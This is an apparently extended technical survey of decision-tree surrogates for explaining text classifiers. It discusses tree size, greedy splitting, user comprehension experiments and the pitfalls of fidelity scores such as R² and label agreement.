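Suppose a review has 60 distinct words and the black box uses only 11 of them. Deep in the surrogate tree, one node holds four altered texts, two labelled praise and two labelled complaint. An irrelevant word such as "Tuesday" separates them perfectly if it remains in both texts with one label and in neither text with the other. If each word remains in a text half the time, independently of the rest, the chance of this is 2 in 16 for any one word. On average, about six of the 49 irrelevant words will separate the labels perfectly, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. The algorithm may well choose one of them, which adds a test that reflects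 only which texts the sampling produced.

This happens more often further down the tree, because each level leaves fewer texts to split. According to scikit-learn's user guide, the number of samples needed to fill a tree doubles with every level. The eli5 tool sets aside 30% of its 5,000 altered texts for testing, which leaves 3,500 for training, fewer than the 4,096 leaves of a full tree of depth 12. Real trees are rarely that balanced, so some branches can go far deeper while others stop early.

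If a user swaps in a scikit-learn tree without a depth limit, eli5's handling of probabilities also makes the tree grow deeper. The tree classifier needs labels, so eli5 expands the training data tenfold by copying each text and labelling the copies according to the black box's probabilities. A text with a 70% probability of praise becomes about seven copies labelled praise and three labelled complaint. No test can separate identical texts, so a leaf that contains copies with different labels can never become pure. The algorithm keeps splitting until it has isolated that combination of words from all others. If most of the probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, the tree can end up with nearly one leaf per altered text.

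A regression tree, which predicts the probability itself, can also grow deep. If the black box returns a slightly different probability for each of 5,000 altered texts, a tree with no size limit can give each text its own leaf. It then matches all 5,000 probabilities exactly, but that is no evidence that it would be right about a new text.

Weighting samples by their closeness to the original text does little to prevent this. LIME gives very little weight to texts with most of their words removed, but according to the user guide, the minimum-samples setting ignores weights. The algorithm will therefore split a leaf to fit a fragment that barely affects fidelity. The guide recommends starting with a maximum depth of 3 and at least five samples per leaf. Either setting would stop much of this growth, but the user has to choose it.

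### Greedy splitting

Most software builds decision trees greedily instead of searching for the smallest possible tree. At each node, it chooses the test that best separates the labels immediately, and it never revises that choice. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that finding the best tree within a size limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

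This works badly when two words are informative only in combination. Suppose a black box treats a review as a complaint if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad". The rule is crude but not absurd, since "bad" alone and "would not return" both suggest a complaint, while "not bad" suggests praise. The smallest exact tree tests both words and has four leaves.

A greedy algorithm can't identify "not" as a good first split. For a review with 60 distinct words, if we ignore the weights, LIME's deletion scheme would produce complaints in 34.5% of the versions that keep "not" and 33.3% of those that lose it. The figures are the same for "lunch", which the black box ignores. If the algorithm splits on "lunch" first, the same problem remains in both branches. If it tests ten irrelevant words on every branch before "not" and "bad", the tree will have 4,096 leaves instead of four.

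Blanc, Lange and Tan (*Top-down induction of decision trees*, 2019) use this kind of rule to show that a greedy tree may grow exponentially with the number of features before it does better than guessing. They also prove that greedy algorithms can build far larger trees than necessary even when each feature pushes the output in only one direction, as when adding a word of praise never makes a positive label less likely.

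Greedy splitting isn't responsible for the 924 leaves, however. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof by Fiat and Pechyony that, for rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, always testing the word whose presence or absence changes the output most often produces the smallest possible tree. This method also produces the smallest possible tree for the spam filter with its pairs of words. A better search could shrink the tree for "not" and "bad" from thousands of leaves to four, but the exact tree for the 11 words of praise is already as small as it can be.

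Experiments suggest that the excess is usually smaller than the worst case. Van der Linden and colleagues describe 1995 tests by Murthy and Salzberg on artificial data for which the true tree was known. The greedy trees were about twice as deep as the true ones, but their average path was close to the shortest possible. In van der Linden and colleagues' own experiments, greedy trees without a depth limit came to match or exceed the accuracy of optimal trees as the amount of data increased, but they never came close to being as small. Drawing more altered texts alone is therefore unlikely to fix a surrogate that is too large.

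Their 109 real datasets had at most 50 features each and excluded large text fields, so the results may not carry over directly to surrogates with one feature per word. None of these studies measures the size of surrogate trees fitted to text classifiers based on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, so they don't show which of the causes matters most for such classifiers.

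### Small trees that mean nothing to a reader

The size of a tree depends heavily on which features its tests can use. If the surrogate for the 11 words of praise could use the feature "at least six words of praise are present", a single test would replace all 924 leaves, and most readers would understand it at once.

But features can also make a tree small without making it clearer. Many neural networks convert a text into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space where similar texts lie close together. Some explanation methods use these coordinates to build the neighbourhood. Cai and colleagues describe one of them, XSPELLS, as sampling points near the original text's coordinates and turning them back into sentences. A tree of depth 1 over such coordinates might match the black box on nearly every sampled text with a single test, such as "is coordinate 17 below 0.42?". The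 reader would learn nothing from it, because nobody knows what coordinate 17 stands for.

This tree is tiny, but it lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, which even the 924-leaf tree has. Cai and colleagues also worry that methods of this kind explain one black box with another that may be even more complicated. In the extreme case, one could give the tree the black box's own output as a feature. The single test "is the black box's score above 0.5?" would then reproduce every label.

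Features with names in ordinary language are better, but the same name can be interpreted in different ways. Clifford and colleagues had different language models apply the same written principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same judgement about 80% of the time when asked again. A tree with three tests on such principles would look easy to read, but readers could still misjudge which texts pass each test. Testing for the presence of a word avoids this disagreement, but testing words one at a time is also what makes the trees so large.

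## How large a tree can people actually use?

Experiments with readers support part of the objection to large surrogate trees. People take longer to answer questions about longer paths, and they make far more mistakes on questions that require reading most of the tree than on questions that require reading one path. But the most detailed of these experiments used trees with at most 11 leaves, so any claim about how well people can use a tree with 500 leaves is an extrapolation.

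### Questions about small trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people to work with trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The tests concern familiar facts, for instance whether an animal has a backbone. The 11 trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and depths from 2 to 7. All the respondents worked in computing or studied it, and many were data-mining experts. They had four kinds of task:

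- *Classify:* find the class that the tree gives to an animal described in a table.
- *Explain:* say which attributes of the animal would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which don't matter if the tree is to give it a particular other class.
- *Validate:* check whether a general statement about a class agrees with the tree.
- *Discover:* find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as the birds that can't fly.

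| Task | Respondents | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Classifying an animal means following one path through the tree, and people almost always got it right. The "explain" task is closer to what someone wants from a surrogate, which is to learn which words matter and what a change would do. About one in eight answers on this task was wrong, even though the trees were small. The "discover" task required people to look through the whole tree, and more than a quarter of their answers were wrong.

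Experience made a large difference on the harder tasks. Data-mining experts got 96% of the "explain" answers and 89% of the "discover" answers right, while students got 83% and 64%. The students had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, so members of the public given a tree as an explanation might well do worse. Testing only whether people can run a tree on an input will therefore overstate the tree's usefulness.

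Piltaver and colleagues also measured how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer each question. This depth affected speed and perceived difficulty more than any property of the tree itself. In the "classify" task, deeper questions significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but didn't affect accuracy. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and hardly any when the answer was near the top of the tree. The two effects were closer in size for the "validate" and "discover" tasks, which require reading more of the tree.

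These results support the distinction between reading a path and reading a tree, and suggest that a person could use a short path in a large tree if someone shows them where it is. Participants in the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, asked for this kind of help. Several objected to seeing even a tree with two features and two layers on the first screen. One participant, looking at a house-price estimate, only wanted the tree to mark their own house's position so that they could follow its features from there.

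When people judged whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Over 90% of respondents in the animal survey found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. Across the 11 trees, average difficulty ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth. Two trees with nine leaves, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, got nearly the same rating.

The way software displays a tree can matter as much as its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31 points. They preferred 4 leaves to 10 by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. A size limit that suits a clear diagram might be far too high for indented text.

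### Other tests of use

An earlier study by Huysmans and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), compared the three formats with business students who had never used any of them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, and the results favoured the tables. So even a small tree isn't necessarily the most readable way to write down a set of rules.

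Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that students in the same experiment answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that above some level of complexity, a model stops being useful in practice.

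To test their operation counts, Slack and colleagues had 1,000 people work through decision trees, logistic regression models and neural networks by hand. People were less accurate as the number of operations rose, both when running a model on an input and when working out the effect of a change to the input. They did better with trees and logistic regression than with neural networks. A tree's operation count depends only on path length, so this result also suggests that people will have trouble with long paths.

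In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied sets of if-then rules by making them longer, defining new concepts in them or repeating terms. New concepts slowed people down the most, greater length had a smaller effect, and repetition had little consistent effect. Shrinking a tree by giving it cleverer features could therefore introduce a new difficulty. The test "at least six words of praise are present" would replace 924 leaves, but the reader would first have to learn which words count as praise.

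A model that people can follow may still not help them notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants who saw a model's estimates of apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see its formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see a formula were worse at detecting and correcting large errors, apparently because they had too much information. This is a problem for surrogates, since people often want one to find out where a classifier goes wrong.

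Experimenters also have to decide how long Lipton's "reasonable time" is. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a survey on trees, rule lists and decision sets, with instructions to skip any question respondents couldn't answer in about two minutes. Under a stricter limit, which a business that has to explain thousands of decisions might need, smaller trees would count as unreadable.

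All these comprehension tests compare people's answers with the model they were shown. A surrogate should also help people understand the black box, which these tests don't measure. Someone who reads the kidney-stone tree perfectly would get full marks and still be wrong about what the black box does when only "kidney" and "pain" are missing. To test whether the surrogate helps, an experimenter would have to ask people to predict the black box's outputs.

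### When people prefer longer explanations

People sometimes rate larger models as better. Two definitions from Fürnkranz and colleagues help interpret these ratings. They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. A model that gives every review the most common label is perfectly comprehensible, since nobody could apply it wrongly, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

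Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets and say which was more understandable. Later researchers give conflicting accounts of the result. Piltaver and colleagues write that complexity and understandability were negatively correlated. Fürnkranz and colleagues write that the students found larger models more comprehensible for data about labour, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more comprehensible for data about contact lenses, which they weren't expected to know.

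The confusion may come from the original wording. Fürnkranz's slides for *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* quote Allahyari and Lavesson as saying that understandability is, at least in some cases, negatively correlated with size, and that larger models are therefore more understandable, which is a contradiction. The account that separates the two datasets seems more informative, because it includes a quotation suggesting that extra steps and attributes may have helped people understand the decisions about labour. But these students only stated preferences, and nobody checked whether they could use the larger models correctly.

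Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a larger experiment on plausibility. They showed crowd workers pairs of rules with the same conclusion, usually one shorter and one longer, that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the first rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odour alone, and the second used its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour together. In total, 258 participants made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs. The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people found longer rules more plausible.

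| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 | not given |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | not given |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the first version of the experiment, people preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two subjects. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some participants had misread "and". A party for "friends and colleagues" is open to people who are only one or the other, whereas a rule with two conditions applies only if both are true. They repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with a new group, who first took a quiz that included rules whose conditions could never be true at the same time. Among those who passed, the preference for longer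 rules disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms.

The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Each path in a decision tree is also a set of conditions joined by "and", so some readers may misinterpret even a short path if it is written as a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that a drawn tree may help, because it shows that all the conditions must hold.

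In another of their experiments, participants saw how many films each film rule covered and what percentage of those it got right. They preferred rules with higher percentages, but the number of films had no significant effect. A surrogate's deepest leaves may contain only a handful of altered texts, all with the same label. If people read these leaves the same way, "100% praise" will impress them more than it should when the leaf contains only four texts.

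None of this shows that people can use a tree with hundreds of leaves. The experiment compared individual rules, and those from association-rule mining had at most five conditions. But a complaint that an explanation is too short can be valid. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 report by Kononenko, in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. In the kidney-stone example, such an expert might reasonably ask why the depth-2 tree leaves out "medication" and "stones".

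### Studies with text

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, explained a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They recruited 42 people online and timed them as they labelled reviews, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. The explanations were LIME's word weights, a logistic regression surrogate, a decision tree surrogate with 20 rules, and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is enough to secure the prediction. The Anchors rules averaged between one and two words, while the tree's averaged about eight in most settings.

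Participants also rated their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most.

| Explanation | Mean satisfaction | Most trusted by (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors was the method that the fewest people trusted, but its hints shortened response times the most, so Cesarini and colleagues concluded that it was the most useful. They also concluded that rules were more useful than word weights.

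But response time is a weak measure of understanding here. People can tell whether a film review is positive without knowing anything about the classifier. They may also answer faster because they accept the hint, and Cesarini and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct. The survey also doesn't test whether anyone could read the surrogate tree, because participants saw rules from it but never had to work through all 20.

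People who chose the tree said they trusted it because, for example, its words were related to films or it sounded like a review. Judging an explanation this way is natural, but it can defeat the explanation's purpose. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts treated "Posting" as a strong sign of atheism. A faithful explanation has to include that word, and people who want explanations to sound sensible may distrust it as a result.

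The tasks in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) depended more directly on understanding a classifier. They used programming questions with tags such as "C#" and "Python". Jain and colleagues compared LIME with logical rules they extracted from a specially designed neural network. Of their 26 survey respondents, 23 had experience in machine learning or computer science.

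Respondents found LIME and the rules about equally easy to understand when explaining a single text, but they did better with the rules on two tasks that used global explanations. In one task, a classifier had learned to associate the irrelevant word "add" with C#. Using the rules, 84.6% of respondents identified the word as the problem, compared with 61.5% using LIME. In the other task, respondents chose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. They were right 73.1% of the time with the rules and 50.0% with LIME, the rate expected from guessing.

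Each of these gaps amounts to only six of the 26 respondents, but the result still suggests that rules can help people find a fault, at least when the rules are short. Jain and colleagues normally build each global explanation from 3 to 10 local ones. If half the leaves of a 500-leaf surrogate tree predicted "complaint", the reader would get 250 rules for complaints, and a word like "add" would be much harder to spot.

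Most of the other experiments used tables of attributes, but path length probably has a similar effect with text, because following a path still means answering one question after another, whether about feathers or the word "refund". Following a path may even take longer with text. Respondents in the animal survey looked up each answer in an alphabetical table of ten attributes, whereas the reader of a surrogate may have to search a whole message for each word unless software marks the words.

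Absent words may make an explanation harder to follow. Piltaver and colleagues found that checking a negated statement about a tree was slower, harder and more error-prone than checking a positive one, and that negation had a larger effect than path length or the number of leaves. The original text's path involves no absent words, but any statement about an altered text has to mention the missing ones. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiment tested negated statements about a tree rather than negative answers along a path.

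### Depth 4, seven items and other limits

Researchers set very different limits on the size of a readable tree. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* compares trees with depth limits of 4 and 20, and takes its range of 5–9 conditions from Feldman (2000). *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN* (2022) uses a depth of 10, selected through computational analysis, in a user study of image explanations. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, compared with 16 for a full tree of depth 4.

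Recent work on tree-building still uses size as a proxy for readability. *Literati* (2026) states that interpretability is highly sensitive to path depth and the number of leaves. On one dataset, its method matches the accuracy of an ordinary 40-leaf tree with 20 leaves by allowing more complex tests. The smaller tree isn't necessarily easier to read, because each test may take more effort. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed readers more than extra length did.

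The range of 5–9 is also the "seven, plus or minus two" that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 for the number of items people can hold in short-term memory. Even if that figure is right, it's unclear what counts as an item in a tree. If each test on a path is an item, a limit of seven allows a tree with up to 128 leaves. If each leaf is an item, the largest tree allowed has seven leaves and a depth of 3 to 6.

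People don't normally have to memorise a tree to use it. To follow a path, they need to know only where they are and what the next test is. According to Piltaver and colleagues, novices learn to keep track by resting the mouse pointer on the current node. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) reports a user study in which people used patterns from decision trees to sort database records into categories. By one measure, their accuracy was good while they could see the patterns but dropped significantly when they had to work from memory.

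Memory limits matter more when someone has to compare distant branches, or when a support worker has to explain a decision over the phone without seeing the tree. These limits don't give a single maximum tree size for every reader and task.

An experiment to test for the threshold that Huysmans and colleagues proposed would need to include trees that people fail to use. The animal survey didn't include any. On average, respondents rated every tree as easier than "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues advise caution about applying their results to large trees.

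## How much fidelity does extra depth buy?

Deeper trees are harder to use, so they need to add enough fidelity to justify the difficulty. Published experiments only partly show how much they add. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits surrogate trees to text classifiers but doesn't report their depth. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) varies tree depth but uses tables of personal and financial data rather than text.

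The two works also measure fidelity differently. State and colleagues count how often the surrogate and the black box give the same label. Li and colleagues use R², which compares the surrogate's errors with those of a constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

As before, *f* is the black box and *g* is the surrogate, and *f̄* is the black box's average output over the neighbourhood. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always returns the average, as a tree with no tests does. R² is negative if the surrogate matches *f* less closely than the average does.

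### Diminishing returns in a simple case

Suppose a review has 60 distinct words and each raises the black box's probability of praise by the same small amount. A linear surrogate can match this black box exactly. The table shows the highest R² that a tree of each depth can reach, first with LIME's way of deleting words (ignoring the closeness weights) and then with a separate coin toss deciding whether each word stays.

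| Depth | Leaves | Highest R², LIME's deletions | Highest R², separate coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

If a coin toss decides whether each word stays, one word's presence is unrelated to the others', so each test accounts for a sixtieth of the variation. In LIME's altered versions of the text, words tend to disappear together, so the tree gives a fair estimate of the probability after only two tests.

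Each further test improves that guess by less. For a very long text, the LIME column approaches *m*/(*m* + 2), where *m* is the depth, so the unexplained part approaches 2/(*m* + 2). Halving the unexplained part left at depth 10 would take a depth of 22, or about four million leaves instead of 1,024.

Most classifiers weight some words much more heavily than others, and a tree that tests those words first will do better than the one in this example. But the example shows that a tree can have an R² of 0.86 and still be unreadable and fit worse than a linear model. The score also depends heavily on the neighbourhood, since the same black box and the same depth give 0.86 with one way of deleting words and 0.17 with another.

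### Trees in place of LIME's linear model

Li and colleagues keep most of LIME's procedure but fit a regression tree instead of a linear model. They try maximum depths from 2 to 10 and use cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a tree on part of the altered samples and scores it on the rest. They choose the tree with the best trade-off between performance and interpretability but give no formula for that trade-off.

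For text, they used two black boxes, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and 2,000 book reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives R² in percent.

| Black box | Surrogate | Sample size 5 | 10 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LIME | 91.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Logistic regression | Tilia's tree | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Decision tree | LIME | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
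| Decision tree | Tilia's tree | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The paper doesn't define "sample size". It is presumably the number of reviews explained, because 400 is the size of the test set.

These gains are very large, especially when the black box is a tree. But a tree is unusually easy for another tree to imitate. Word deletion never adds a word to the review, so the black box's tests for words not in the original review always give the same result. The surrogate only has to learn the tests for words that are in the review.

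The result for logistic regression is more surprising, since trees are bad at representing sums. In the example with 60 equal words, no tree of depth 10 could get above 0.86. The classifier may have relied on only a few words in each review, or the way Li and colleagues computed the score may have favoured the tree. The chosen depths would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give them. It only describes the trees as shallow, which here could mean anything from 4 to 1,024 leaves.

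The surrogates being compared also differ in size. For a review with 60 distinct words, a linear surrogate has at most 61 parameters. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaf values, so it has far more room to fit the black box. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deeper trees are less interpretable and limit the depth for that reason.

The person who receives the explanation doesn't have to read the tree, however, because Tilia turns it into an importance score for each feature, based on how much the tests on that feature improve the fit. These scores can't be negative, so Li and colleagues treat them all as positive for the class being explained and negative for the others. A word of praise in a negative review could therefore appear as a reason for the negative label, although the tree would show that the word counts against that label.

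### When the neighbourhood changes

Li and colleagues also used their tree in four variants of LIME, on eight tabular datasets with random forests as black boxes. With LIME's own sampling, the tree had a higher R² than the linear model in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 0.32. The gain was similar with S-LIME, which adjusts the number of samples.

The tree's advantage nearly disappeared with two methods that build the neighbourhood differently. CALIME generates samples that respect causal relations between features, and DLIME uses real training examples similar to the one being explained. With these methods, the tree improved fidelity in only three of 42 comparisons, and it sometimes did much worse. On the diabetes data with CALIME's samples, the linear model had an R² of 0.94 and the tree 0.76. Li and colleagues write that Tilia has the highest fidelity in every class they tested, but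 the linear model's score of 0.94 is higher than any tree's score on the diabetes data.

They suggest this is because carefully chosen samples may be less varied, which leaves a more flexible surrogate with less to capture. If so, a tree's advantage on text could also shrink when the altered versions read like real sentences, but they didn't test this.

The results for BayLIME are harder to explain. BayLIME keeps LIME's sampling but fits a Bayesian linear model instead of an ordinary one, so replacing that model with a tree should work about as well as it does in plain LIME. But for one class of the iris data, the tree scored 1.00 in LIME and 0.52 in BayLIME. Li and colleagues suggest that BayLIME's prior assumptions may dominate, but those assumptions belong to the Bayesian model that the tree was supposed to replace.

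Li and colleagues also hoped that trees would make explanations more stable. They repeated each explanation five times and measured how much the importance scores differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With LIME's sampling, the tree was more stable in 11 of 20 comparisons, and the average difference fell by only 0.02. For S-LIME, the average difference rose by 0.03. On the three datasets with 100 or more features, the tree lowered the difference by 0.11 on average across all the methods.

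Their theoretical argument for stability assumes that the best test at each point in the tree is clearly better than the second best, so a slightly different sample leads to the same test. This assumption can easily fail for text. In the example with 60 equal words, all possible first tests are equally good, so which word ends up at the top is random.

### From depth 3 to depth 5

State and colleagues built a tool that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what would have to change for a person to get a different prediction. The tree can be a surrogate, so they measured how its size affects fidelity. They used census data about income to fit global surrogates to XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many trees, and tested the surrogates on people left out of the fitting.

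| Maximum depth | Most leaves possible | Fidelity | Conditions in the rule for a prediction | Rules leading to the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% | 2.98 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% | 3.15 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% | 4.17 | 14.40 |

The last two columns are averages per person, and the fourth leaves out people for whom the tree was less than 80% confident. The first extra level added 1.9 percentage points of fidelity and the second only 0.8, while the number of rules leading to the other label more than tripled.

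A small gain in fidelity can still change the answer to a particular question. State and colleagues measured how often changing only a person's sex reversed the surrogate's prediction. It did so for 6.9% of people at depth 3, 5.2% at depth 4 and 4.8% at depth 5. Someone who used the smallest tree to look for discrimination would have found about 40% more cases than someone who used the largest. The experiment doesn't include the black box's own rate, so it isn't clear how close even the deepest tree came to it.

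For local surrogates, State and colleagues generated 10,000 samples around each person and again kept some for testing. They held categorical features fixed and varied continuous ones by up to one standard deviation. The table compares local and global trees with a maximum depth of 3 on their five datasets.

| Dataset | Features that vary | Global fidelity | Local fidelity | People with at least one rule for the other label (local) |
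|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 4 of 8 | 92.1% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German Credit | 3 of 20 | 76.7% | 95.2% | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 of 10 | 98.3% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 8 of 11 | 92.1% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 6 of 14 | 90.5% | 99.1% | 80% |

Local trees had higher fidelity than global trees on four of the five datasets and shorter rules on all five. On the income data, the average local rule had 1.27 conditions, compared with 2.98 for the global tree. This supports the usual argument for local surrogates, that a smaller region needs a smaller tree.

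But the regions were small partly because so many features stayed fixed. In the South German Credit data, where the local tree had its greatest advantage, only three of 20 features varied. The local tree did worse only on the dataset where every feature varied. Five datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The equivalent for text would be to delete only a few chosen words, and it wouldn't be surprising if a small tree then fitted well.

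The supplement to *REASONX* covers a wider range of depths on the income data. As the depth limit increased, the number of leaves in global trees grew exponentially, while local trees stayed much smaller. Local trees already had high fidelity at shallow depths, and it soon levelled off, so most of the permitted depth added little fidelity.

The same may not hold for every text surrogate, because State and colleagues fitted their trees to labels, and a surrogate fitted to probabilities can grow much larger.

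### Softer tests instead of more levels

A surrogate can also gain fidelity without becoming deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) first fits an ordinary tree to the altered samples, then converts it into a small neural network with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. The network's tests can give graded answers, so an input just above a cut-off gets a weak yes and one far above it gets a strong yes. Training then adjusts all the tests and leaf values together to reduce the weighted error.

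They compared this neural tree with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight tabular datasets. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers, and the scores are R².

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
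| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree beat the ordinary tree on every dataset. But the linear surrogate beat the ordinary tree on Diabetes and both trees on Ames Housing, so replacing the linear model with a tree doesn't reliably improve fidelity. Better sampling can help as much as a new kind of surrogate. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but samples differently, reached 0.91 on Ames Housing and 0.83 on Breast Cancer, ahead of the neural tree on both.

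In the neural tree, an input goes partly down both branches at every test, and every leaf contributes to the output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that people can still trace a path from the top to a leaf, but that path no longer determines the output. They calculate the answer to a test as tanh(γ(*x* − α)), where *x* is the feature's value, α is the cut-off and γ, which was 1 in their experiments, controls the sharpness. An answer of 1 is a definite yes and −1 a definite no. If they applied this to text, with *x* = 1 for a word that is present and a cut-off of 0.5, the test would start out with an answer of about 0.46 for that word. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader would have to combine all the leaves, so the neural tree loses the main advantage that a large ordinary tree still has, which is that a single prediction needs only one path.

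The paper doesn't report tree depth and leaves text to future work, but one of its results bears on the book reviews. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers to the black box, the ordinary tree's fidelity levelled off or fell after two or three layers, and the linear surrogate's R² often dropped below 0.2. Both black boxes that Li and colleagues used for text were much simpler than these networks, so their scores of over 99% may be a poor guide to how well a tree would imitate a modern language model.

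### Scores from the wrong samples

Any of these fidelity scores can be too high if researchers compute it on the samples they used to fit the tree. A leaf predicts the average output of its samples, so each sample pulls the prediction towards its own output. Suppose a tree divides 5,000 altered texts evenly among 1,024 leaves, using tests unrelated to the black box's output. Each leaf holds about five texts, and on average the R² will be about 0.20 on the 5,000 texts and −0.20 on new ones. Tree-fitting software widens this gap because it picks whichever tests happen to fit the samples best.

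A fair score therefore needs samples that weren't used to fit the tree. State and colleagues and the eli5 tool use such held-out samples. Li and colleagues use them to choose the depth but don't say whether their reported R² comes from them too. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say only that theirs comes from altered samples in the neighbourhood. This uncertainty matters most for deep trees, since a tree with four leaves fitted to thousands of samples has little capacity to memorise them.

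Held-out samples don't help if nearly all of them are easy. The kidney-stone tree scored 98.4% on such samples, but a tree with no tests would match that score. If a classifier keeps the same label for 98% of the altered texts, a tree with no tests can agree with it 98% of the time, so a 500-leaf tree that agrees 98.5% of the time gains only half a percentage point. Reports of label agreement should therefore include the score of a tree with no tests, which is the share of the most common label.

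Some of State and colleagues' results have the same problem. For 35% of the people in the South German Credit data, the local tree contained no rule leading to the other label, even though average fidelity was 95.2%. They attribute this to neighbourhoods too narrow to cross the black box's decision boundary. If every sample in a neighbourhood has the same label, a single leaf achieves perfect fidelity but can't show what would change the outcome. The high global fidelity on Give Me Some Credit should also be compared with a baseline. About 93% of those borrowers belong to one class, so a tree with no tests would probably reach close to 93% fidelity.

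A surrogate can be bad even when its accuracy is nearly perfect. In the eli5 example that changes at most three characters per version, the surrogate has an accuracy of 0.999 but a divergence of 0.71. The black box in this example classifies newsgroup posts by sequences of four or five characters, and it gives the post about kidney stones a probability of only 0.565 for the medical group.

The linear surrogate fitted to the altered versions gives the original post a probability of 0.958 for that group, so it is off by 0.39 on the text it is supposed to explain. A deeper tree wouldn't fix this, because the samples vary too little to learn from.

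R² is less vulnerable to this mistake, since always predicting the average scores 0. But it can mislead in another way, as the 60-word example shows. LIME's neighbourhood contains many nearly empty texts, and a surrogate can get a high R² by telling these apart from nearly complete ones. The person asking for an explanation may care only about what happens when one or two words change.

### Matching the outputs without finding the words

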